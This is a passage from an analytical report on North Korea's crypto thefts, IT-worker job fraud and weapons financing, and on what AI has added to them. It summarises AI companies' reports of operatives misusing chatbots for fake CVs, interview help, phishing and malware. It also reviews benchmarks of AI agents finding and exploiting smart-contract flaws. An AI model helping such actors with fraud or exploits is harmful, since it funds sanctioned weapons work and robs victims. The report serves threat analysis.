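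These figures are hard to reconcile with the separate estimates. Theft and at least $2 billion of arms sales would leave no more than about $400 million of the $3.6 billion for all other income. But the MSMT's lowest estimate for IT workers is $350 million, recorded exports were about $360 million in 2024 based on the Bank of Korea's figures, and labourers brought in at least $450 million if 2024 was like 2025. Adding these three sources to theft and arms sales gives about $4.4 billion, of which theft would be 27%. If the war brought in $5 billion a year and all of it counted as foreign currency, theft's share would be only about 16%.

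The MSMT's calculation also uses the gross value of the thefts. If the hackers lost 20% of the money in laundering, for example, theft's share of the MSMT's total would fall from a third to about 29%. A share for 2026 is even harder to calculate, because the thieves have turned little of the Binance money into cash. Any estimate of how much of North Korea's foreign currency comes from hacking, including the Panel's figure of about 50%, depends heavily on how much Russia pays and how much of that is in money.

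## What connects the money to the missile and nuclear programmes

Even a reliable figure for North Korea's foreign income wouldn't show how much of it goes into weapons. The financing link, the causal path by which money from cyber theft or fraud pays for weapons, passes through ministries, trading companies and suppliers whose accounts outsiders can't inspect. Investigators know a fair amount about who commands the hackers and IT workers, but much less about how the proceeds are spent. The most widely repeated claim, that cyber activity pays for 40% of the weapons programmes, is also one of the hardest to check.

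### Who the hackers and IT workers work for

According to the MSMT, nearly all of North Korea's hacking, laundering and IT work is done under, and for the benefit of, bodies that the UN has sanctioned for their part in the weapons programmes. One of these bodies is the ruling Korean Workers' Party, which runs the whole state, so working for it is weak evidence of a link to weapons. Others design or build the weapons themselves.

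The Ministry of Atomic Energy Industry manages the nuclear weapons programme from day to day, including the research centre at Yongbyon. One of its offices runs the Korea Mangyongdae Computer Technology Corporation (KMCTC), which has IT workers in the Chinese cities of Shenyang and Dandong. The MSMT found them using identities from nine countries and often holding several jobs at once. In late 2023 some of them got work with a Chinese regional hospital network under false pretences. The Panel of Experts had already reported that the ministry used IT teams to earn foreign currency, so the MSMT isn't the only source for this claim. But in its case study of KMCTC, the MSMT doesn't report how much the company earns or what the ministry does with the money.

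The Munitions Industry Department, a party body, oversees missile and nuclear weapons work. Its 313 General Bureau, formed in 2015 from much of the state's Korea Computer Center, has more IT worker companies than any other North Korean organisation, according to the MSMT. The department's 75 Guidance Bureau sends workers to China through the Ryugyong Technology Company. The department also has its own hackers, according to CNA.

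The department's research academy, the Second Academy of Natural Sciences, develops missiles and probably nuclear weapons. It has a team of IT workers in Laos who work through a front company, Sangsin Trading Corporation. In spring 2023, one of them posed as a woman from the Gulf to sell a fake cryptocurrency investment, and at least one investor could not withdraw their money. The MSMT says the team earned more than $2.5 million between mid-2019 and mid-2024.

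That is about $500,000 a year, and if the workers handed over the usual half, the academy received about $250,000. In 2025, a North Korean agent expected to pay nearly $1 million for a single armoured vehicle. The Laos team's earnings may have paid for some useful electronics, but they can't have covered much of the cost of a missile programme.

TraderTraitor, which took most of the stolen cryptocurrency in 2024 and 2025, belongs to the Reconnaissance General Bureau, an intelligence agency. The bureau also trades arms through a company, Green Pine, but the MSMT does not describe the bureau as designing missiles or making bomb material. So the hackers, who bring in more money than the IT workers, have a looser organisational link to the missile and nuclear programmes.

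The chain of command is good evidence that these people work for the state. The MSMT thinks Kim Jong Un can probably contact the bureau's hacking units directly about important operations. But the chain of command is much weaker evidence about spending, because it shows which bodies receive the money but not what they buy with it. The bodies above the IT teams spend some of the earnings on building projects and consumer goods. Andariel, another of the bureau's hacking groups, extorts ransoms partly to cover its own running costs, such as renting servers. The IT company Kyonghung sends much of its income to a trading bureau under Office 39, which manages money for the leadership.

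### What anyone is known to have bought

Evidence of purchases would link the money more directly to the weapons. The best example is Ryugyong, a company that both earns foreign money and buys military goods. In 2025 its IT workers used at least two false personas to hold jobs at more than eight companies in the United States, Canada, India, the Netherlands and Ireland. Meanwhile, other North Koreans at the company tried to buy drone propellers, batteries and cameras in China or have them shipped through it. They also had diagrams of missile guidance circuits and shipping lists for precision bearings.

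The MSMT concludes that the IT workers' earnings "likely partially funded" the company's purchases. This is a reasonable inference, since a company with its own foreign income would probably use some of it to pay foreign suppliers. But the team doesn't publish an invoice or a bank transfer that connects the earnings to the purchases. The parts Ryugyong tried to buy were for drones. Only the diagrams and shipping lists point towards missiles, and neither shows that a missile part reached North Korea.

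Some North Korean officials have tried to do without banks. The 221 General Bureau is the country's main arms dealer, and the UN sanctioned it under its former name, the Korea Mining Development Trading Corporation (KOMID). The MSMT reports that since at least 2023 this bureau and other officials have been trying to use cryptocurrency as ordinary payment, mainly the stablecoin USDT. It gives five examples:

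- In 2024 a purchasing agent tried to sell several tons of gold for about $300 million in USDT.
- In 2025 the same agent planned to buy the armoured vehicle with USDT.
- In late 2024 officials of the 221 General Bureau had a contract to sell portable air-defence missiles to a buyer in Sudan for more than $10 million in USDT.
- In January 2025 another official sold military radios and ground radar to a customer in Laos, who paid partly in USDT.
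- In 2024 a North Korean company called Sinyang tried to pay for Russian fuel with USDT.

Three of these deals would bring money into North Korea. Only the armoured vehicle and the fuel are purchases, and the MSMT describes both as plans or attempts. Neither is a missile or nuclear part, and the team doesn't say that any of the USDT came from a theft. Still, hackers who already hold USDT could pay such a supplier directly, without an over-the-counter trader or a Chinese bank account.

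The most direct connection between stolen cryptocurrency and an arms dealer is in Cambodia. According to the MSMT, the representative there of Green Pine, which trades in weapons, controlled accounts containing some of the money stolen from the Ronin bridge in 2022. A North Korean in Cambodia also used accounts at Huione Pay to move some of that money in 2023. The MSMT does not say how much the Green Pine representative controlled or what he did with it. He may have been buying arms, or he may just have been a trusted North Korean well placed to help with laundering.

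Another case links laundered money to purchases, but not to weapons. A financier named Sim has moved money for North Korea with helpers in China, the United Arab Emirates and elsewhere. The MSMT describes associates who laundered money by cashing out cryptocurrency and using money mules, people who pass funds through their own accounts. The laundered money then paid for "products and services" that the team believes were meant for North Korea or its proxies. That phrase could cover goods useful for making weapons, such as machine tools, or consumer goods, such as cigarettes.

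The American court cases against people who helped North Korean IT workers don't show whether the wages funded weapons either, because prosecutors traced the money only as far as accounts abroad. They can convict a facilitator of fraud without showing what North Korea bought, so they have little reason to spend years trying to find out. Chinese bank records would help, but China has shown no sign of investigating the accounts.

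A complete case would trace one sum of money from a theft to a trader, then to a bank account, and then to a supplier whose part turned up in a missile. Investigators have documented most of these steps in separate cases, but no published case traces the same money through every step.

### The Panel's estimates of 40% and 50%

The Panel of Experts' March 2024 report included two estimates that seem to avoid this problem: that cyber activity brings in about 50% of North Korea's foreign currency, and that it pays for 40% of the country's weapons of mass destruction programmes. The Panel attributed each figure to a single unnamed state and published no method for either.

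Press reports dropped much of this uncertainty when they repeated the figures. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Wages of North Korean overseas IT workers seized to fund Govt* (2024) reproduces a headline in which North Korea's cyber activities "fund 40% of WMD program: UN report". DW's *How crypto heists help North Korea fund its nuclear program* (2024) more cautiously gives "as much as 40%", though this turns an estimate into an upper limit. Neither wording shows that the figure came from one government.

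The 40% is the share of the weapons programmes' cost that cyber money covers, not the share of stolen money that goes to weapons. Testing it therefore requires a figure for the programmes' total cost, which North Korea doesn't publish. Outsiders estimating that cost have to put a price on soldiers' labour and state-owned factories, and the answer depends heavily on whether they use North Korean wages or world prices.

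The 40% figure does at least imply a total cost for the programmes. The Panel counted about $750 million in thefts in 2023. If all of it went to weapons and covered 40% of their cost, the programmes cost about $1.9 billion ($750 million divided by 0.4). But the 40% may refer to several years, and "cyber activity" may include IT workers' wages. The table shows how much the estimate changes under these different readings. It uses the MSMT's estimate of IT worker income in 2024, which was slightly lower than in 2023, and compares the results with the Bank of Korea's estimate of national income in 2025.

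| What counts as cyber income | Amount a year | Implied cost of the weapons | Share of national income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thefts, averaged over 2017–2023 | $430 million | $1.1 billion | 3% |
| Thefts in 2023 | $750 million | $1.9 billion | 6% |
| Thefts in 2023 and the low estimate for IT workers | $1.1 billion | $2.8 billion | 8% |
| Thefts in 2023 and the high estimate for IT workers | $1.55 billion | $3.9 billion | 11% |

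The same 40% is compatible with weapons spending of $1.1 billion or $3.9 billion. All four results also assume that every stolen dollar went to weapons, but the MSMT reports that some of the money went to building projects and consumer goods. If only half of the money stolen in 2023 went to weapons, the spending figure falls to about $940 million. A country that puts weapons first could spend any of these amounts, so the calculation doesn't refute the 40% estimate. But an outsider can't check the estimate without knowing what the unnamed state was counting.

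One estimate puts cyber income at half of North Korea's foreign currency earnings, and the other puts it at 40% of the weapons bill. If both refer to the same income, and all of it goes to weapons, the weapons must cost 1.25 times all the foreign currency the country earns, whatever the size of the thefts. North Korea also has to import fuel and other goods, so it can't be spending more than its entire foreign income on weapons year after year.

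There are two possible explanations. The weapons bill may include wages and materials that the state pays for in won, in which case cyber money could cover nearly all of the foreign purchases and still be only 40% of the total. Or much of the cyber money may go to other things. Both are probably true to some extent, but in the first case the programmes depend on cyber income for almost everything they import, while in the second they may need much less of it.

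The 50% figure is easier to test because there are separate estimates for other sources of foreign currency. The $750 million in thefts, the lowest estimates for IT workers ($350 million) and labourers abroad ($450 million), and about $360 million in recorded exports add up to about $1.9 billion. Theft makes up 39% of that total, and theft and IT work together make up 58%. The years don't quite match, and the total leaves out anything Russia paid. Still, 50% looks like a reasonable guess for 2023, provided that Russia was not yet paying much in cash. It is probably too high for 2024, for which the MSMT puts theft at about a third of a much larger total.

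The Panel also reported that the agency that sends an IT worker abroad takes most of his earnings and often uses them to buy goods for North Korea, according to a summary by Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. This supports the idea that the wages pay for imports, but "goods" covers far more than weapons. The amount available for these purchases is also uncertain, because the Panel put the workers' earnings at $15,000 to $60,000 a month, well above the MSMT's average of $10,000.

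### What the programmes would lose without the money

Money is fungible, meaning that money from one source can replace money from another. Even if investigators traced a stolen dollar to a missile part, they would not know whether the purchase depended on the theft, because North Korea might have bought the part anyway with other funds.

Even if stolen money paid for all of North Korea's weapons parts, the weapons programmes might lose nothing if the thefts stopped. Suppose the country has $2 billion in hard currency and spends $500 million on weapons parts, $1 billion on food and fuel, and $500 million on building projects and luxuries. If $700 million of the total came from theft and the thefts stopped, Kim could cancel the building projects and luxuries, and might take the other $200 million from food and fuel, leaving weapons spending unchanged.

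If a ministry spends stolen money on cement, that may free other money for missiles. A record of what the stolen money bought would therefore be weak evidence for or against a link to the weapons programmes. That link depends on what the government would cut if it had less money, and its behaviour since 2006 suggests that it would cut weapons last.

The fungibility objection is weaker for IT workers' wages than for the big thefts, because the North Korean state doesn't seem to keep all its foreign money in one place. The atomic energy ministry, the missile academy and the munitions bureaus each have their own IT workers, who hand over a share of their pay to the organisation that sent them. If the academy lost its team in Laos, the central government might not replace the income, and the academy might have to delay a purchase even though the country as a whole could afford it. The proceeds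 of the big thefts, however, are large enough for the leadership to want to decide how to use them.

The timing is another reason to doubt that theft is essential. North Korea tested what it called a hydrogen bomb and flew its first intercontinental missiles in 2017, about when it began to concentrate on stealing cryptocurrency, so it must have paid for nearly all the work behind those tests in other ways. Its hackers had already robbed banks, but the $81 million they took from Bangladesh's central bank was small compared with what the country then earned from exports.

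This shows that North Korea could develop the weapons without stealing cryptocurrency, but not that it could have kept up the same pace after the 2017 sanctions made most of its exports illegal. It has since turned to mass production, without the old export income to pay for the parts.

Russia has since become another source of money. If its war has brought North Korea about $5 billion a year, a fairly small part of that in cash would replace the proceeds of an ordinary year's thefts. Russia may also be supplying some parts and technology, which would reduce what North Korea has to buy in China.

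The main counterargument is that the programmes need imported parts, and foreign suppliers want hard currency. Lee Ho-ryung, a South Korean defence analyst, told CNA that North Korea can't make every component and has to buy parts and build factories. Lee said of how the country had covered the cost that "it would have been with money that came in through financial theft", and also pointed to its small recorded exports.

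Lee is right that North Korea needs the parts, but his conclusion depends on ruling out other sources of money, and recorded exports are only one of them. Labourers, IT workers and Russia also bring in money. It is also unclear how much the parts cost. The goods Ryugyong was looking for included batteries and cameras, which are cheap. A small amount of hard currency may buy much of what a missile factory can't make. If so, the money would be essential, but almost any source could provide it.

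Theft probably mattered most between the export bans of 2017 and the growth of Russian payments after 2022. In those years it was one of the few sources of income North Korea could still increase. Without theft, the programmes would probably have continued, but with fewer foreign parts or deeper government cuts elsewhere. Since then, theft has brought in more money, but each stolen dollar has probably made less difference to the weapons.

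### Why a theft as large as Binance might not buy more weapons

It is wrong to treat 40% as a fixed share of whatever the hackers steal. If 40% of the $6.3 billion taken from Binance went to weapons, the programmes would receive about $2.5 billion, which is more than the $1.9 billion that the same percentage implies for their entire cost in 2023. The calculation also leaves out the frozen coins and the cost of laundering the rest.

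The programmes can use only so much money in a year. The Yongbyon reactor produces a limited amount of plutonium, and paying its operators more won't increase its output. North Korea has a limited number of missile engineers and test sites. It can buy parts only from distributors who are willing to break sanctions, and customs officers are more likely to notice a larger order.

Suppose the programmes can use at most $600 million of imports a year. If the hackers bring in $750 million after laundering, up to 80% of it could go to weapons. If they bring in $2.1 billion the next year, no more than 29% could go to weapons, and the programmes would be buying the same parts. The extra $1.35 billion would go to something else.

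North Korea may be saving the stolen money. The state-owned First Credit Bank already holds reserves in dozens of cryptocurrency wallets, according to the MSMT. The leadership could also spend the money on construction, imported goods or its conventional forces. Some might go into more hacking. South Korea's military thinks the North's cyber force has grown by about 20% in two years, according to CNA, and new recruits need computers, servers and false identities.

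Savings could still help the weapons programmes later. In this example, if Russia stopped paying after the war, a reserve of $1 billion would let the programmes keep importing at the same rate for more than a year and a half. A very large theft could also raise the limit, because North Korea could offer smugglers higher prices, build another factory or buy machine tools it previously couldn't afford. The effect would appear slowly and be hard to distinguish from that of Russian help.

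The first few hundred million dollars a year are likely to matter most to the weapons programmes, because they pay for parts that North Korea can't buy with won. Money beyond that mainly gives the government more choice about everything else. A theft four times the size of the Bybit theft would therefore probably add less than four times as much to the weapons programmes.

### Stealing designs instead of money

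Hackers can also help the weapons programmes without stealing money. According to the MSMT, North Korea has stolen South Korean and British designs and used technology from them, in fields including uranium processing, air defence and submarine-launched missiles. It says observers found stolen South Korean optical and rocket technology on a reconnaissance satellite that North Korea launched in 2023.

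The MSMT also says that North Korea developed its submarine missiles faster by stealing South Korea's technique for cold launch, in which gas pushes the missile out of its tube before the engine ignites. It bases these claims on South Korean press reports, several of which repeat statements by the country's police or spy agency. It is unclear from the reports how much time the thefts saved.

Some of the people who steal money for North Korea also steal information. Andariel extorts ransoms, but it mainly spies on defence, aerospace and nuclear organisations. In 2024 Moonstone Sleet, another North Korean group, stole data from an American aerospace company and demanded 100 bitcoin for its return. IT workers have stolen information too, including files from the California defence contractor. In March 2025 the Chinese authorities arrested a North Korean IT worker who had allegedly stolen information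 about Chinese military technology, according to a press report the MSMT cites.

Fungibility is much less of a problem with stolen designs than with stolen money. A drawing of a launch tube can't replace a drawing of a centrifuge in the way that a dollar from Bybit can replace a dollar from coal. If engineers use the drawing, the theft has contributed to a particular weapon. They might eventually have worked out the design themselves, so its value is the time and failed tests it saved them. Russia may now be giving North Korea some of the same technology in return for weapons and troops, in which case stolen designs would save North Korea's engineers less time than before.

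## What AI has added to the thefts and the job fraud

North Korean hackers robbed the Ronin bridge eight months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. North Koreans were also working for foreign companies under false names long before they could use chatbots to write cover letters. AI uplift is only what AI has added to these already considerable abilities.

The evidence about that gain comes from three groups with very different information. AI companies can see how customers use their models. Security analysts study a theft afterwards and judge whether the thieves had help from AI. Academic researchers test AI agents, which are language models connected to software that lets them run programs and take other actions largely unsupervised. A test can show that an agent can find a flaw in a program, but not that any North Korean has used an agent to steal.

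### How IT workers have used chatbots

In August 2025 Anthropic described how North Korean IT workers had been using its Claude models. Front-end development (building the parts of a website or app that users see) made up 61% of the activity, general programming 26%, interview preparation 10% and server programming 3%. About 80% of the use appeared to come from people who already had jobs.

Before they were hired, workers used Claude to invent career histories, fit their CVs to job advertisements and get help during live coding tests. Once hired, they asked it to write and correct code, explain colleagues' messages and draft replies. Some questions were very basic. Anthropic's examples, which it simulated rather than copied, include how to use Outlook and what an emoticon means.

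Anthropic concluded that these workers did not seem able to write code or communicate professionally without Claude, yet they passed interviews and satisfied their employers. North Korea used to train its IT workers for years at places such as Kim Il Sung University, which probably limited how many it could send. If people with little training can now do the job, that limit has gone, and each worker may also be able to hold several jobs at once.

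That would be a large uplift, but the logs are weaker evidence for it than they seem. The company can see what a worker asks Claude but not what he does without it, so a competent programmer who asks only about things he doesn't know will look ignorant in the logs. The investigation also started from cases that were already public, and the workers who get caught may be less skilled than the rest. Some IT workers are certainly good programmers, like the developers in Laos who kept an American client for eight years, mostly before ChatGPT existed.

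Both descriptions could be accurate, because the workforce probably includes both good and poor programmers. AI would then help the poor ones most, and would let managers send out people they once would have kept at home. But Anthropic refers only to "a large number of accounts" and doesn't say how many workers were that dependent on AI, so outsiders can't tell whether these workers were a new kind of recruit or the weaker members of the existing workforce.

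OpenAI found similar activity but was less sure who was behind it. The June edition of OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes ChatGPT accounts used to prepare material for apparently fraudulent job applications. The users' behaviour matched what others had reported about North Korean IT workers, but the company could not determine their locations or nationalities. It thought some might be contractors, including people in the United States, hired by a core group to fill in applications and operate hardware. So the person using the chatbot may be a facilitator rather than a North Korean.

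North Koreans were using tools such as ChatGPT to create identities for remote jobs by November 2023, when the security firm Palo Alto Networks identified a campaign it called Wagemole. According to the MSMT, an exposed GitHub account contained their false CVs, scripts for introducing themselves and model answers to common interview questions.

Fortune (2025) reported that IT workers at cryptocurrency companies had used AI to pretend to be in another country. AI presumably helped with their faces, voices or English, since a chatbot can't change where a laptop connects to the internet. The workers still need laptop farms for that.

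### How hackers have used chatbots

There is less evidence about the hackers. The MSMT says that chatbots help them write more believable phishing messages and develop malware code. OpenAI says in a case study, *Cyber threat actors* (2025), that it banned accounts whose users had researched intrusion tools, phishing, malware and cryptocurrency targets. It describes the accounts as only "potentially associated" with known North Korean groups. The MSMT links some of the accounts to CryptoCore and says they were used to debug code.

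The MSMT also says that CryptoCore and TraderTraitor have obtained ChatGPT accounts, and that TraderTraitor acquired accounts with DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, in 2025. This is the most direct public evidence of AI use by TraderTraitor, the group that takes most of the money, but it is very limited because the MSMT does not describe what the group did with the accounts.

In another case, OpenAI banned Korean-language accounts whose users wanted help with malware and the servers that control infected computers. The activity overlapped with a campaign against South Korean diplomatic missions, which suggests spying rather than theft. OpenAI blocks access from North Korea and said it could not independently establish who these users were.

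One group of hackers tried to use Claude and failed. They belonged to Contagious Interview, a campaign that sends programmers fake coding tests containing malware. On 22 October 2024 they opened four accounts. Anthropic's automatic checks banned two immediately, and the hackers abandoned the others without typing a prompt. Anthropic therefore had to guess what they might have wanted, and its list includes better malware and more convincing coding tests.

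The campaign carried on anyway. The hackers produced new malware, adopted a new way of tricking people into running it, and infected more than 140 victims. This suggests they did not need Claude, though they may have used another company's model.

### What AI companies can't see

An AI company can study only the accounts it has identified among users of its own models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that the people OpenAI catches seldom use just one platform and may switch between AI models for different parts of a job. If an IT worker prepares for an interview with ChatGPT and does the work with Claude, each company sees only part of what he does.

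AI companies cannot see some uses of AI, or cannot tell who is behind them. DeepSeek publishes models that anyone can download and run on their own computers, so nobody else has a record of the prompts. Criminals also steal API keys, the codes that let a program use a customer's AI account. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a hacker who ran a campaign for a month entirely on stolen keys, so his activity appeared under the names of the keys' owners. North Korean hackers who already steal passwords could easily do the same.

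The number of North Korean accounts that AI companies have banned is a poor measure of how much North Koreans use AI. It is an even poorer measure of uplift, because someone can use a chatbot every day for tasks he could do himself. The October 2025 edition of OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* found that the people the company caught, of all nationalities, were generally adding AI to their existing methods rather than building new ones around it.

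### Claims about AI in the 2026 thefts

After the Binance theft, some analysts said AI had probably helped. Nick Carlsen, a senior investigator at TRM Labs, thinks TraderTraitor's novel techniques suggest it uses AI extensively, according to The Straits Times' *North Korea's hackers supercharge crypto heists with AI skills*. Park Seong-su, a researcher at the security firm Zscaler, told the same reporters that AI tools had greatly lowered the barriers to the necessary skills and sped up these operations.

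Carlsen infers the use of AI from the thieves' methods. The article does not specify which techniques he means, and a new technique can have other causes. TraderTraitor had twenty months after Bybit to practise and to study other exchanges, and North Korea's cyber force seems to have been growing. Park is speaking generally about what AI makes possible. Neither man cites prompts, seized computers or AI-written code from the thefts. They may have evidence they can't share, but the public case so far is an expert's impression.

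Experts told The Straits Times in the same article that TraderTraitor may have only a dozen or so members, which makes the idea more plausible because a team that small would benefit from anything that speeds up programming. But the group robbed Bybit in February 2025, when AI models were much less capable, and nobody has shown that it was larger then.

The speed of the thefts doesn't show whether AI helped. The Bybit theft came 17 days after the first laptop was infected. The Binance theft took nine days counting from the takeover of the wallet engineers' computers, but almost five months counting from the first intrusion in June.

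The fake interview at Binance is also ambiguous. Software could have generated the face the engineer saw on the video call, or the hackers could have paid someone to appear, as North Korean IT workers already do.

Accounts of the Binance theft mention AI only on the victim's side. An engineer was trying to install an AI coding tool, and the hackers later used the victim's internal AI tool. *AI-Assisted Commit Enables North Korean Malware Attack on Crypto Trading Agent* (2026), an OECD incident database entry, describes another example. Claude Opus had helped write a code change for an automated trading program, and the change brought in a malicious package linked to the Contagious Interview hackers. The package gave them access to users' wallets. The entry's summary is AI-generated and does not represent the OECD's official view.

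If AI tools make victims careless or give hackers another way in, North Korea can steal more even if its hackers never use a chatbot. Assessments of AI uplift usually measure how much a model helps the person using it, so they would miss this effect.

### Whether AI agents are laundering the Binance money

Elliptic has found no evidence that AI agents are directing the laundering of the Binance money. The transfers look like the work of ordinary scripts, programs that follow fixed instructions and can split coins among thousands of wallets without any AI. Elliptic also noticed that the activity pauses at times that fit a working day in Pyongyang.

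The *DPRK Crypto Threats Report* says that North Korean hackers typically start at midnight UTC (9 a.m. in Pyongyang) and work at least 15 hours a day, six days a week, which would mean stopping around midnight local time. An unsupervised AI agent would not need to stop then, so the pauses suggest that people are starting the scripts and supervising them.

The pauses are less helpful for identifying those people. China is only one hour behind Pyongyang, so the pauses could reflect the working hours of the professional launderers in China whom Elliptic's founder suspects of helping. The hackers also don't always keep office hours, as the Binance transfers began just after five in the morning in Pyongyang.

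Elliptic's finding is narrower than the claims that AI helped with the theft, but it is better supported because it rests on public transactions that other firms can check. Elliptic has good grounds for doubting that AI agents are running the laundering by themselves, but the ledger can't show whether the launderers had any help from AI. It would look much the same if a launderer had asked a chatbot to write the scripts, or supervised an AI agent only during his shift.

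### Tests of AI agents on smart contracts

Researchers have tested whether AI agents can find and exploit flaws in smart contracts, the programs that hold and move cryptocurrency. Such tests are convenient because a researcher can copy a blockchain as it was on the day of a real theft and let an agent try to repeat the theft without touching anyone's money.

*Re-Evaluating EVMBench* (March 2026) tested 26 AI agents, each a different combination of model and supporting software, on EVMbench, a collection of known flaws, and on 22 real incidents that the models could not have seen in training. The best agent found 47.5% of the flaws in the collection and 65% of those in the real incidents. Every agent found the flaw in six of the real incidents, and those six involved well-known kinds of mistake. But no agent completed an exploit from start to finish for any of the 22.

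Finding a flaw was therefore much easier for these agents than stealing money with it. However, the test measured agents working alone. On EVMbench, hints from people raised the score for exploiting flaws from 62.5% to 95.8%. North Korea has experienced hackers who could give such hints, so a score for unaided agents probably understates what its hackers could do with an agent. Companies have also released stronger models since March, so the result of zero may no longer hold.

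In June, *CyberChainBench* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) introduced a larger test based on 541 real thefts across nine blockchains. An agent may have to find the flaw, write a working exploit or repair the contract. The researchers check each repair by replaying the original attack along with legitimate transactions, to see whether the new version stops the thief without blocking customers. They grade exploits by economic impact, and each case record includes how much the real attacker made.

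Scoring an agent by the money it steals makes the test more relevant to weapons financing than only counting flaws. But the amount stolen on a copied blockchain is a gross figure that does not account for rival thieves, frozen coins or the cost of laundering. A complete measure would also subtract the cost of running the agent. A thief can profitably repeat an attack on hundreds of small contracts if the agent uses $50 of computing to steal $5,000, but not if it uses $6,000.

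These tests also measure a skill that North Korea has rarely relied on. The security firm CertiK, quoted by Modern Consensus, says that in nearly a decade of North Korean operations the main way in "has almost always been people". Most break-ins began with fake investors, fraudulent job interviews or malicious code projects. Even the Bybit theft, which involved a smart contract, relied on deceiving the signers rather than on a flaw in the contract.

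AI agents could help North Korea earn more from flaws in smart contracts, but other thieves and the companies that write the contracts can use the same agents. Whoever finds a flaw first can either fix it or use it to steal the contract's funds. There is no obvious reason why North Korea would be first more often than anyone else, but it does have a clear advantage in running patient deceptions with state support.

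### Whether anyone has measured the uplift

No published study appears to compare what North Koreans achieve with and without AI. In its 2026 cases, Anthropic tries to judge uplift, which it defines as how much more harm an actor caused with AI than without, in terms of speed, scale and depth. But the cyber operations it describes involve Russian and Chinese spies, criminals and activists rather than North Koreans, and the company had to estimate how each would have done without Claude.

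Another way to estimate AI's uplift is to check whether income rose as chatbots spread. The MSMT thinks IT workers earned slightly less in 2024 than in 2023, which counts against a very large uplift. But payment companies were closing the workers' accounts and employers were learning to recognise them, so income might have fallen further without AI.

Income per worker might be a better measure, but the estimates are too rough to show whether it rose or fell. The UN's older figures of up to $600 million and 3,000 to 10,000 workers abroad imply $60,000 to $200,000 each. The MSMT's figures of $350 million to $800 million and 1,450 to 3,200 workers imply about $110,000 to $550,000. The change could be anything from a fall of almost half to a ninefold rise, depending on which ends of the ranges are compared. The MSMT's count also includes workers inside North Korea, whom the UN's count left out.

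The amounts stolen are no better a guide to what AI has added. Chainalysis's annual total tripled between 2023 and 2025, while AI models were improving quickly, but the amount stolen also rises with coin prices and the size of the targets. Binance lost more than Bybit mainly because the wallets the hackers reached held more money. Coin prices don't explain the difference, because the stablecoins taken from Binance, which hardly change in price, were alone worth more than twice the whole Bybit theft.

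The average North Korean theft in 2026, leaving out Binance, was smaller than in 2021. If AI were making thefts larger in general, these ordinary thefts should have grown. AI may have helped the hackers carry out thefts that would otherwise have failed, but there is no sign of that in the averages.

Defenders also use AI, which makes any change in the amount stolen harder to interpret. According to Modern Consensus, Binance has credited its AI-powered security tools with saving $10 billion. Like most claims about attackers, that figure is weak because it depends on what would have happened without the tools.

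### Why AI probably matters more for IT workers today

For now, AI has probably added more to the job fraud than to the largest thefts. An IT worker is paid to write code and messages, and chatbots are good at both. They can make a weak programmer acceptable to an employer, and may give a good one time for a second job. AI companies have also observed IT workers using chatbots this way, whereas the claims about TraderTraitor's use of AI rest mostly on inference.

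AI doesn't remove every limit on the fraud. Each new job still tends to require an identity, a payment account and often a company laptop in someone's house. A worker who doubles his output but has only one facilitator may not be able to accept twice as many jobs. Some of these steps are getting easier to automate. Anthropic describes a Russian-speaking criminal who used bots to open accounts on exchanges and marketplaces and pass their identity checks. North Korea could use the same method, but a person would still have to plug in the laptop or give a urine sample for a drug test.

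In the largest thefts, the hackers already have the skills, but they mostly lack a way into one of the few companies that hold billions of dollars. "Their bread and butter is the human part," Carlsen told The Straits Times. Deception made both the Bybit and Binance thefts possible, and it did not require AI. A model might still help an elite team understand unfamiliar code quickly, or write a program that empties a wallet correctly on the first attempt.

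Groups that contact very many people probably gain more from AI than TraderTraitor does. CryptoCore's hackers already write to hundreds of employees, and a chatbot could help them write to many more in better English. Anthropic argues that AI lowers an attacker's costs while leaving the possible payoff largely unchanged, which makes smaller targets worth attacking. In an analysis of 832 accounts it banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, Anthropic also found that the most dangerous users now differ from the rest in how well they organise AI systems to work together, rather than in technical skill. If that applies to North Korea, its second-rank groups may catch up with TraderTraitor in skill, though not necessarily in access to rich targets.

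The small chance of a very large theft complicates this judgement. If AI lets IT workers earn a quarter more than they otherwise would, it would account for $70 million to $160 million of their wages on the MSMT's estimates for 2024, and the state might get half of that. If AI raises the yearly chance of another theft the size of Bybit by ten percentage points, that would add about $146 million a year on average, before laundering costs. Both assumptions are invented, but they show that a slight improvement in an elite unit's chances could bring in as much as a big improvement in the work of thousands of people. The slight improvement would also be almost impossible to detect, because such thefts are so rare.

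### What data would show it

Companies and governments already hold much of the information needed to measure uplift, but it is scattered among them.

| Question | Useful data | Who is likely to have it |
|---|---|---|
| Do IT workers hold more jobs at once than before chatbots? | Jobs per worker each month since 2021 | Freelance platforms, payment companies, prosecutors |
| Do less skilled workers now pass interviews and keep their jobs? | Test results, reviews of their code, dates of hiring and dismissal | Employers and staffing agencies |
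| Do workers depend on a particular model? | Their output before and after losing access | AI companies together with employers |
| Do hackers deceive more people? | Messages sent, replies and infections for each campaign | Security firms, exchanges, networking sites |
| Do hackers work faster once inside? | Time between each stage of an intrusion | Firms that investigate breaches |

The third question is the most likely to get a clear answer. When an AI company bans a group of North Korean IT workers, the workers' employers could check whether their code got worse or arrived later in the following weeks. If nothing changed, the workers either could manage without AI or had switched to another model. A sharp decline in quality or speed would be good evidence that they depended on the banned model. The AI company would have to tell the employers quickly, and the employers would have to delay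 dismissing the workers. Few would want to do that once they knew the workers were North Korean.

A controlled experiment would avoid that problem. Researchers could recruit inexperienced programmers, give half of them a current AI model, and compare how many in each group passed a realistic interview and completed a month of ordinary work. This would measure how much AI helps people of similar ability, but not how many such people North Korea has or how many jobs its facilitators could support.

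Even good averages would be of limited use for the elite hackers, because there are so few large thefts to compare. The hackers' chatbot prompts would be more informative. At least one government seems to have been watching a TraderTraitor hacker's activity before the Bybit theft, and it may know what he and his colleagues ask chatbots to do.

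## How AI developers and regulators score cyber and weapons risk today

Leading AI companies publish frameworks that list the dangers they test new models for before release. They tighten their safeguards once a model reaches a capability threshold. Help with theft or job fraud could already count as help with weapons if one of the listed dangers is broad enough to include it.

### What the frameworks cover

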